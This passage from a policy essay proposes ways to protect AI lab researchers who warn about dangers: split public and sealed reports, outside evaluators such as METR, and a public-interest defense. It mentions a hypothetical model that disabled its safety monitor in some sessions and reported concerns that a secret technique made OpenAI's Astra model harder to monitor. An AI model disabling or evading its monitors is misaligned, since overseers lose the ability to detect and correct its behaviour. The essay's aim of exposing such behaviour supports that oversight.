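But most warnings don't require revealing a lab's most valuable secrets. The researcher in the example can say that the model disabled its monitor in three of 200 sessions without explaining how the lab trained the model. A contract could protect algorithmic secrets for two or three years and expressly allow her to report dangerous behavior, failed tests and false safety claims. The lab would lose little of its advantage over competitors, since knowing how often its model misbehaved wouldn't enable them to build a better one.

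When the evidence does contain a secret, a report can have two parts. The public part would state the danger, its severity and the author's confidence, and a sealed part would give the method to someone able to check it. The trade secret immunity already allows something similar in court filings. SB 53 also takes this approach for models that labs use only internally, keeping their risk assessments private but giving the state confidential summaries. Such a system needs expert readers, and LawAI notes that California's agencies still need to acquire that expertise.

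Outside evaluators could do some of this reading. OpenAI's fired researchers urged the company to keep its promise to let outside evaluators work inside it, and in November it announced agreements with METR and three other groups. The groups may publish their own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. A lab could misuse such cuts to soften a conclusion, so evaluators would need the right to say publicly when a cut had changed what readers could learn.

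Some researchers will still find no official channel open to them. Canada's public-interest defense for intelligence staff, which normally requires them to try official channels first, offers a model for protecting researchers who go public. It resembles the last request in the Right to Warn letter. An AI version could require researchers to leave out technical details the public doesn't need in order to understand the danger, and it would have to cover former employees explicitly.

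The hardest case is a danger that comes from the secret method itself. In September 2026, The Information reported concerns that a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model made it harder to monitor. Anyone who explained why would reveal part of the technique, and rivals might then copy it, which would spread the danger. A confidential report to an evaluator or regulator suits such a case better than an article. The evaluator or regulator would still have to say publicly whether the model was safe to use, even if the explanation stayed confidential.
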